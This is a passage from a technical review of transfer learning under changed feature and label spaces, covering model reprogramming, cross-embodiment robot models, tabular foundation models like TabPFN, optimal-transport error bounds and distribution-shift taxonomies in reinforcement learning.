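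Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a lasting advantage with another language model, T5, in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*. The networks with random weights stopped improving, while the pretrained ones continued to a lower error. This held for three model sizes and three ways of encoding the measurements. However, a version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions did worse than random weights for the first six million tokens of time-series data. This negative transfer occurred when there was little target data, which is when a developer most needs the source. The instruction-tuned version is better at language tasks than plain T5, so the best language model isn't necessarily the best starting point.

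The two studies share several authors, and Roger and colleagues call the wider evidence contradictory. Some other researchers found little benefit from language pretraining and attributed the good results to the network's design or to how it encoded the measurements. A developer working with a new kind of data should probably run the control themselves.

### Reprogramming a frozen network

Model reprogramming goes further and leaves every weight of the old network unchanged. The developer changes only the inputs and how to interpret the outputs. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced it as a possible attack in which someone secretly uses another company's model for their own purpose. They made image classifiers count squares and recognise handwritten digits. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) describes later uses of the method for transfer.

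In the simplest version, the developer places the target input inside a larger input of the size that the network expects, and fills the space around it with trainable numbers:

new input = padded target input + M × δ

The mask M is 0 where the target input is and 1 everywhere else, so δ changes only the border, which is the same for every input. If the network takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values) and the target input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the border has 147,456 values to train, far fewer than the more than 23 million parameters of ResNet-50.

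A constant border can affect the predictions because the network isn't linear. Suppose one unit calculates max(0, x + p − 5), where x comes from the target input and p from the border. If x is always between 0 and 2 and the border is blank (p = 0), the unit always outputs zero. With p = 4, it outputs zero when x is below 1 and a positive number when x is above 1, so it separates the inputs into two groups. But no border will help if the label depends on something that none of the network's units respond to.

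The developer must also translate the outputs. In one of Chen's examples, a network trained on photographs has to detect autism from graphs of connections between brain regions. The developer assigns the old labels "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" to autism and three other labels to its absence. If the network gives the fish probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the score for autism is their average, 0.20. The prediction is autism if the other three labels have a lower average.

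These assignments can be random, since the names of the old labels don't matter, but other choices work better. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024) describes a method that counts how often the network predicts each old label for each new class, then pairs the most frequent matches. A refined version repeats the count during training, because changing the border also changes the predictions. A trainable layer can instead convert the old outputs into new ones. All of these methods need labelled target examples to train the border, and usually to choose the label pairs.

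According to Chen, reprogramming requires the target to have no more input values and no more classes than the source. The hospital's old model meets neither requirement, because an X-ray has far more values than the model's 20 inputs, and the five complications outnumber its two labels. A developer could do the reverse and fit a 20-column patient record into a large image network. Reprogramming is therefore mainly a way to reuse large models for small problems.

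The developer doesn't always need access to the network's weights. If a company sells only predictions, the developer can try small changes to the border and keep those that reduce the error. Chen reports that researchers used this method to reprogram two commercial image services and a traffic-sign classifier for several biomedical tasks for about 20 US dollars.

Results vary a lot between tasks. In one study that Chen cites, a speech-recognition network reprogrammed to classify time series matched or beat the best alternative on 19 of 30 datasets. In another, researchers represented the units of biochemical sequences as combinations of English tokens and reused language models to predict properties such as toxicity. With little data, this worked better than training from scratch.

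*You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) gives more recent figures for a frozen image network, ResNet-18. Its method was 92.8% accurate on satellite images and 88.0% on flowers, but only 49.8% on food dishes and 34.9% on car models. All of these inputs are images, so this is easier than Case 4. Accuracy varies partly because the number of classes differs, but also because a frozen network can't learn to detect the small details that distinguish one car model from another.

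Chen also presents a theorem, from the time-series study, which aims to explain when reprogramming works:

target error ≤ source error + 2√K × W

K is the number of source classes, and W measures how far the network's outputs for the reprogrammed target data are from its outputs for the source data. W is the smallest average distance you would have to move one set of outputs to turn it into the other. The formula suggests that a developer should start with an accurate source model and make W small.

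However, the bound can't hold as stated, because W, like the alignment measures in Case 1, doesn't depend on which outputs belong to which label. If the source model is perfect and the reprogrammed target data produce the same mix of outputs as the source data, W and the source error are both zero, even when those outputs are unrelated to the target labels and the predictions are no better than guesses. In this case, though, the developer has target labels and can measure the error directly.

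### Training one network on many formats

Another approach is to train a single network on many kinds of input and output from the start, in the hope that it learns what they have in common. Zhang, Liu and Suen distinguish two versions. In the synchronous version, every task uses all the kinds of input. A hospital might combine a scan and a blood test to predict both a diagnosis and its severity, so the network can learn one combined representation for both tasks. In the asynchronous version, each task has its own kind of input, such as photographs for object recognition, recordings for transcription and text for translation. No example connects a photograph with a recording, so any benefit has to come from the layers the tasks share.

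The network in "One Model To Learn Them All" (Kaiser et al., 2017) is an early example of the asynchronous version. It learned eight tasks together, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). Separate modules converted images, sound and text into a common form, a shared body processed the result, and a decoder produced the output.

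The network parsed 11.7% of sentences completely correctly when it trained on parsing alone, 12.7% when it also learned to classify images, and 14.5% when it learned all eight tasks. Pictures of objects contain no information about grammar, so either the shared layers must have learned something more general, or the extra task kept the network from fitting the small set of parsed sentences too closely. The figures aren't enough to tell which. The joint network was well behind the specialised models of its time on several tasks, scoring 86% against their 95% on a standard test of image recognition.

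Joint training on text, images and sound has since become common in large AI models. It works well for formats included in the training, but any other format still needs a new input module and often a new output module. The developer has to train these modules on target data, as with ORCA.

### Robots with different bodies

This problem arises in robotics when developers want to train one robot on demonstrations from another. One robot may have a single arm and a fixed camera, and another may have two arms and cameras on its wrists. The inputs differ because the cameras are in different places, and the outputs differ because the motors need different commands. Developers want to reuse demonstrations because new ones take a lot of work to collect, since a person usually has to steer the robot through each task.

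A network that controls several kinds of robot first needs a common format for actions. One option is to describe the gripper's movement with seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for opening and closing. This leaves out the details of the arm, but it doesn't suit a robot with two arms. For its 2024 robot model π0, the company Physical Intelligence instead used a list of 18 numbers, long enough for its most complex robot, and filled the unused places with zeros for the others. Even in a shared format, the same number may set a speed on one robot and a position on another, and the network has to infer from the camera images which robot it is controlling.

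In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project, a collaboration of 21 institutions, assembled more than a million recordings from 22 robots. RT-1-X, a model trained on the combined data, was tested in several laboratories. In those with little data of their own, its average success rate was about 1.5 times that of the laboratories' own methods. For robots that already had a lot of data, it did no better than a model trained on that robot's data alone, probably because it was too small to learn from so much varied data.

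Tests of the project's larger model, RT-2-X, showed more directly that skills can transfer between bodies. Researchers tested it on one robot, using skills that appeared only in another type of robot's recordings. The success rate was 75.8%, compared with 27.3% for a similar model trained without the mixed data. When they removed the other robot's recordings from the training data, the rate fell to 42.8%. This is a useful control because the network and most of the training data stayed the same. The experiment shows that a known robot can learn new skills from others, but it doesn't test whether the model can control a new body, because the tested robot was itself in the training data.

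Results from 2025 suggest that pretraining also reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Nvidia tested its model GR00T N1 on a humanoid robot. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the available demonstrations, the model succeeded in 42.6% of attempts, compared with 10.2% for a standard method without the pretraining. With all the demonstrations, the rates were 76.8% and 46.4%. The two methods used different networks, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Here too, the model had seen the same type of robot before.

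Google DeepMind came closer to a test of Case 4 with Gemini Robotics On-Device, also in 2025. It trained the model on one type of two-armed robot, then adapted it to a different two-armed robot and to a humanoid. The company said the model could learn new tasks from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations, but adapting to a new body may well take more. A fair test would train the pretrained model and an untrained model with the same architecture on the same demonstrations from the new robot, and compare how often each succeeds.

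### Learning how to learn from a table

Tabular foundation models learn to infer, from a few labelled rows, how the columns of any table relate to its labels. They can apply this procedure to a table whose columns and classes are both new, without first finding a link between the old and new columns.

TabPFN learns the procedure from artificial tables. Zhang, Tan and colleagues explain how its developers produced about 130 million of them for the version released in 2025. A program draws a random structural causal model, as for Drift-Resilient TabPFN. Each equation in the model can be a small neural network or a decision tree, so the relationships include smooth curves and sudden jumps. The program then generates rows from the equations, using one variable as the label and others as the features.

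Each table provides a complete exercise in prediction. The program splits its rows into example rows, which keep their labels, and query rows, whose labels are hidden from the network. The network reads both groups and gives a probability for each possible label of each query row. Training minimises

loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct label)

over the query rows of all the tables. Because every table follows different rules, remembering one of them is no use for the next. The network can do well only by using the example rows.

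In statistical terms, it learns to approximate a Bayesian prediction:

P(y | x, example rows) = Σ P(y | x, rule) × P(rule | example rows)

The sum runs over all the rules that could have generated the table (with infinitely many rules, it becomes an integral). Suppose there are only two rules, equally common in training. Under rule A, the label equals the first column 90% of the time, and under rule B it equals the second column 90% of the time. The query row has a 1 in the first column and a 0 in the second. Without any example rows, the probability that its label is 1 is 50%.

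Now suppose that the network sees an example row in which the columns differ and the label equals the first. The probability of rule A rises to 90%, and the prediction for the query row becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

After three such rows, rule A is almost certain, and the prediction is about 90%. TabPFN does something similar with a vast number of possible rules, but it never lists them. Its roughly seven million parameters produce the prediction directly, and they stay the same for every new table.

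The network also has to accept tables with any number of columns. *TAFFY* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes how a recent model does this. The model takes the values in each row in groups of three and turns each group into 128 numbers, using the same weights for every group. Further layers combine the groups into a list of 512 numbers for each row, however many columns the table has. The model adds information about the labels to the example rows, then compares every row with the example rows several times before predicting the missing labels.

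The same column can hold blood pressure in one table and income in the next, so the network has to infer from the example rows how each column helps predict the label. Class names have no fixed meaning either, so "class 2" is defined by what the rows with that label have in common.

To vary the exercises, Li and colleagues built half of their artificial tables from up to four related settings. These settings differed in the mix of inputs, the class frequencies or some of the causal mechanisms. In their tests, TAFFY had the best average rank on all six groups of classification datasets and all five groups of regression datasets. Average rank doesn't show how large the lead was, and these results don't isolate performance under shift.

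For tables, the control can be an ordinary tree model fitted to the same labelled rows. TabPFN's developers found that it outperformed such models on more than 50 benchmark datasets with up to 10,000 rows, according to Zhang, Tan and colleagues. The developers have since released three newer versions, up to TabPFN-3.5. The advantage depends on how well the artificial tables represent real ones, so TabPFN may help less on a table with an unusual structure.

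These models still need target labels. The example rows must have the same columns as the query rows, and their labels must come from the same list of classes. In the hospital example, the old readmission records can't serve as example rows for predicting complications from X-rays, because they have neither the right inputs nor the right labels. The developer would have to turn each X-ray into columns of numbers, perhaps with a pretrained image network, and provide example rows for patients whose complications are known. If none of these patients had pneumonia, the model could not predict it, no matter how many tables it was trained on.

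The example rows should also resemble the patients the model will be used on, because training normally draws both groups of rows from the same process, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. If the link between columns and labels changes, a hospital can replace the example rows with recent labelled ones without retraining the network.

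## How firm the boundaries between the four cases are

Whether a target has a new feature space can depend on how a developer names the columns, even though the names don't change the data. In an earlier example, a clinic measures body mass index in one setting and patients report it in another. If the developer names the column "BMI" in both settings, only the probabilities differ, which is Case 1. If the developer names the columns "measured BMI" and "reported BMI", the target has a column that the source lacks, which is Case 3.

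### Merging the spaces

A developer can remove the boundaries by putting the old and new inputs into one larger space, and the old and new labels into another. In the hospital example, the merged feature space contains every possible X-ray and 20-column record, and the merged label space contains "yes", "no" and the five complications. Source and target then share both spaces, so every change is formally Case 1.

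| Original case | The same change in the merged spaces |
|---|---|
| Case 2 | The same records occur, but P(y\|x) puts all its probability on different labels |
| Case 3 | X-rays have probability zero in the source, and records have probability zero in the target |
| Case 4 | Neither the target's inputs nor its labels ever occur in the source |

The merger is mathematically sound and suggests that the four cases are only a matter of description, but it makes problems look easier than they are. Case 3, for example, looks like covariate shift, which a developer can correct with source labels and unlabelled target inputs. That correction fails here because the weight of every X-ray has a zero in the denominator, and the old model still can't take an X-ray as input.

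### Where the source has no data

Chen and Xia prove a lemma showing that, in the merged space, data determine P(y|x) only for inputs that can occur. If an input has probability zero, every value of P(y|x) is equally valid, because none affects the joint distribution. If the target contains inputs that have probability zero in the source, the average of the source's P(y|x) over the target is therefore arbitrary.

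Suppose a hospital has treated only young patients, 5% of whom return, and 60% of the target's patients are old. The source's average return rate on the target's patients is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × r

where r, the source's rate for old patients, could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average could therefore be anywhere between 2% and 62%. If the source has only records and the target has only X-rays, it could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

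Without overlap, the data also can't show whether P(y|x) has changed. In the earlier example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2. The rule "predict 1 between −½ and 1½" fits both settings, so this looks like covariate shift. But the rule "predict 1 above −½" fits the source just as well and is wrong for half of the target inputs, which makes the same data look like concept shift.

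Case 1 without overlap therefore resembles Case 3, since in both the developer needs some further link between source and target. The main difference is that in Case 1 the shared columns suggest a link. A patient aged 66 is close to one aged 64, so the developer can assume they have similar chances of returning. This assumption may be wrong, but there is no obvious way even to judge how close an X-ray is to a 20-column record.

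### Comparing nearby inputs

Chen and Xia use distances between inputs to define concept shift even when source and target don't overlap. Their method, optimal transport, pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance is as small as possible. They then define

input shift = average distance between paired inputs + β × entropy term

concept shift = average distance between P_source(y|x) and P_target(y|x) for paired inputs

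The entropy term measures how far the pairing is from a random one. Each comparison uses an input that occurs in the source and one that occurs in the target, so both probabilities are defined.

The entropy term ensures that there is only one best pairing. In Zhao and colleagues' example, every target input lies to the right of every source input, so all pairings have the same average distance, 2. One pairing matches only inputs with the same label, and another only inputs with different labels, so without the entropy term the concept shift could be anything from 0 to 1. With any positive β, random pairing is best, so labels differ in half of the pairs and the concept shift is ½. This value is unique, but we can't tell from it which rule is right for inputs the source never contained.

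The definitions lead to an error bound:

target error ≤ source error + L_h × L′ × input shift + L × concept shift

L_h is the fastest rate at which the model's predictions change with the input. L′ and L are the fastest rates at which the loss changes with the prediction and the label, respectively, and both are 1 for absolute error. If the source error is 0.05, L_h is 0.2, the input shift is 0.5 and the concept shift is 0.1, the target error is at most 0.05 + (0.2 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.25.

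A developer needs target labels to estimate the concept shift. The estimate also includes ordinary unpredictability in the labels, because it compares individual labels instead of probabilities. Suppose two identical hospitals both have a return rate of 11%, and the features contain no information about who returns. The labels of two paired patients will differ 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 20% of the time, even though there is no concept shift. This excess disappears only if the features fully determine the label.

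Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a public contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes. The 9,000 examples came from 180 enzyme families, all with the same 20 features and the same kind of label. They trained a model on 60 families and applied it to the other 120. The estimated bounds followed the actual errors fairly closely, and they attribute the model's failure to generalise mainly to concept shift. However, they chose the 60 families with the smallest error before training, so the others may already have been harder. Thousands of contestants had also struggled with the task, which suggests that Case 1 can be very difficult.

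Optimal transport can't replace the link that Case 3 requires. If a developer doesn't know which X-rays resemble which records and gives every pair the same distance, the best pairing is again random. The method becomes informative only once paired data or outside knowledge provide a meaningful distance.

### Text as a common format

Language models make the merged space practical because they can take and produce almost any text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) describes how a prompt turns a change of task into a change of input. In its example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review, so the same x has two different labels. The paper calls this label shift, but it is concept shift in the terminology used here. Adding the kind of product to the input removes the conflict.

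A model can also learn a single P(y|x, t), where t is an instruction describing the task, instead of a separate P(y|x) for each task. For example, a hospital could give a model the same record with the question "Will this patient return within 30 days?" or "Which of these five complications is most likely?" Both answers are text, so a change of label space becomes a change in the instruction.

If training included both questions, there may be no shift. If it included only the first, P(y|x, t) is undefined for the second, as the lemma implies. The model may still answer the second well because it has learned from many similar instructions, but its knowledge then comes from those instructions rather than from the shared format. It is often impossible to tell which situation applies. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed a shift between training and test data without checking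 for one, sometimes because the training data were not public.

Models that accept text and images can answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented, which suggests that a common format does not make the cases equivalent. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 such models each question as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. To exclude reading errors, they counted only questions whose letters and digits the model could copy out perfectly. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats for 90.7% of questions, Phi-4 for 14.9%, and the smallest DeepSeek model for 6.6%.

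The lowest scores partly reflect weak models. A model that guessed independently among four options would give the same answer in all three formats about 6% of the time. But guessing can't explain Phi-4's results on school mathematics problems without answer options. The model solved 85.9% of them in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three. Some of this gap may be general instability, which could be measured by comparing answers to three differently worded texts. Most models did better with text, though, so the format also matters. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with text and 77.0% with images.

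Telling models to copy out the text before answering helped some of them but lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions by 13 percentage points. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of these effects is probably out of date.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked for the cause inside three models that accept both audio and images. They gave each model the same multiple-choice items as audio and as images, and studied its internal signals when it chose an answer. Three directions in these signals were enough to recover the chosen answer 94% to nearly 100% of the time. Two other directions helped predict whether the audio and image answers would differ.

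Cho and Park could make the two answers disagree by shifting the signals along the answer directions in only one format. Making the same shift in both formats mostly preserved agreement. Shifting the signals along the two predictive directions had almost no effect, so those directions predict disagreement but apparently don't cause it. Removing the average difference between audio and pictures did not make disagreement harder to predict. This suggests that disagreement depends on the individual item, and that subtracting each format's average, as in the earlier cat and dog example, may not remove it.

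A program that uses a language model often accepts only answers in a certain format, which in effect defines its label space. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared different instructions for presenting the same tasks. When Phi-4 had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, 85.3% of its outputs began with extra formatting marks. The evaluation program could read only 2.8% of its answers, and accuracy was 0.7%. The choice of instructions barely affected Qwen-2.5-72B. Phi-4's failure is weak evidence of how well it could solve the tasks, and a less strict evaluation program might fix much of it.

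However, some of the loss is in the reasoning itself. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that requiring GPT-4o-mini to answer in either JSON or XML lowered its accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 28 percentage points. The larger GPT-4o lost 12 to 13 points. When GPT-4o could solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards, it did better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Whether the case predicts the difficulty

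A higher case number does not necessarily mean a harder problem. Suppose a readmission model is right for 90% of patients. In Case 1, a complete reversal of the rule would reduce its accuracy to 10%. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped labels in real datasets, accuracy fell by at least 52 points. In a mild Case 4, the target hospital might replace one minor column and add the label "transferred", which applies to 2% of patients. If filling in the missing column reduces accuracy on the other patients to 88%, and the model gets every transferred patient wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 88% ≈ 86%.

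The reversed rule is much more harmful than the new class but easier to repair. With 20 labelled patients, the developer would find that the model was right on about 2 instead of 18, and swapping its two answers would restore its 90% accuracy. About two-thirds of the time, the same 20 patients would include no transferred patients, and so no examples of the new class.

It also matters whether a feature or class is added or removed, although the four cases don't make this distinction. Zhou notes that a model can usually ignore a class that disappears but needs special treatment to handle a new one. Case 3 covers both losing and gaining a column, but only losing one makes the old model worse.

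Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested the same seven tabular models under several kinds of change. They used TabFSBench, the benchmark of missing columns that they had built earlier. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best. The recalculated column ranks the models by the study's average accuracies and errors on tables with missing columns.

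| Model | New classes | Removed features, reported | Removed features, recalculated | Shifted distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| XGBoost | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| CatBoost | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Simple neural network | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| RealMLP, a tuned neural network | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| ModernNCA, a nearest-neighbour network | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
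| TabPFN v2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The best model depends on the kind of change. CatBoost ranked first under shifted distributions and last at detecting new classes. By the recalculated ranks, the simple neural network did best with missing columns, but it ranked last under shifted distributions. Good performance in one case is therefore not a sound reason to choose a model for another.

Some of the study's conclusions don't match its figures. Random Forest's reported rank of 1.8 for removed features is hard to explain, because it never placed above fourth in the 15 comparisons with missing columns. Cheng and colleagues also write that CatBoost and Random Forest consistently outperform TabPFN v2, but Random Forest's overall rank of 3.93 is worse than TabPFN v2's 3.53, even with the doubtful 1.8 included. They call XGBoost the best model under shifted distributions, but CatBoost ranks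 slightly higher in their results.

The results on new classes are the weakest. The researchers removed one class from the training data and tested whether the model was less confident about its members. They report that TabPFN v2 was best on all four datasets, but it was second on one and third on another. Its rank also means little, because hardly any model could detect new classes: 22 of the 28 AUC values were between 0.45 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The exceptions all came from two wine datasets, where every AUC value is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests very few test records. The test was also crude, because it counted a record as new only if the model's highest probability fell within a fixed range.

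The size of the change can matter more than its type. In the TabFSBench results described earlier, CatBoost lost little accuracy when 20% of the columns were missing and far more when 80% were, although both are Case 3.

### What other classifications add

Zhou also lists four kinds of change: new classes, lost or added features, changed distributions and changed objectives. A changed objective fits none of the four cases, because the inputs, labels and probabilities can all stay the same. In Zhou's example, the operator of a sensor network first wants accurate monitoring and later wants to save energy.

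Cheng and colleagues' results show that a new objective can change which model is best. On a diabetes dataset, Random Forest had the highest accuracy, 87.6%, but an F1 score of only 0.06, because it rarely identified people with the disease. XGBoost was slightly less accurate, at 87.2%, but had an F1 score of 0.24. A hospital that wants to find patients with diabetes would prefer XGBoost.

Adapting to the new objective may take little work in this example. The two models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.81, so the hospital could keep Random Forest and lower the probability at which it predicts diabetes. Other objectives can require a new model, and some conflict with each other. Zhou suggests looking for the Pareto front, the set of models that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

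Hupkes and colleagues also classify changes by the stage at which they occur. A language model may go through pretraining, fine-tuning and use, with different data at each stage. If a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its own records and another hospital then uses it, the change at fine-tuning might be Case 2 and the change at use Case 1. Assigning a single case number to the whole process would leave out one of these changes.

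Reinforcement learning needs further distinctions. In this field, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and it learns to make the total reward large. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, factor a single step as

P(s, o, a, s′, r) = P(s) × P(o|s) × P(a|s, o) × P(s′|s, a) × P(r|s, a, s′)

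where s is the state of the surroundings, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. This gives five things that can change: the starting state, the way the agent observes it, the way the agent's decisions are carried out, the dynamics (how actions change the state) and the rewards. All five can change while the possible observations and actions stay the same, so the four-case scheme would put them all in Case 1.

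The agent's own behaviour also affects its data. If a robot learns to open doors, it will see more rooms, even though the building hasn't changed. Wibowo and colleagues therefore don't count a change in the observations as a shift if it comes only from learning. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule aren't a shift either, but a change in that rule is.

Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is mirrored. It still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it can't detect either change from the observations alone, as with the flipped cat and dog labels. Unlike an image classifier, the agent can move and notice that the picture shifts the wrong way.

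Methods that handle one of these changes often fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of agents that control a simulated robot hand. The table shows how much of its original success rate each of two methods lost. The losses are approximate because the original rates come from published charts.

| Method | New colours, easy | New colours, hard | New camera view, easy | New camera view, hard |
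|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 30% | 64% | 18% | 43% |
| PIE-G | 24% | 30% | 17% | 81% |

PIE-G handled new colours better, while SGQN handled a large change of camera view much better. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed one component at a time while three agents were learning to reach a goal on a grid. DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, but that change was the most harmful for PPO. Each result comes from only five runs on a simple task, so the exact rankings may not hold elsewhere.

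The boundaries in this scheme also depend partly on how a change is described. Wibowo and colleagues classify lighting as part of the starting state if it stays fixed during a run, and as part of the dynamics if it moves. They define the action as what the agent chose before any noise, so they treat random noise in a robot's movements as a change in the dynamics. If they defined the action as the movement the robot actually made, the same noise would be a change in how the agent's decisions are carried out.
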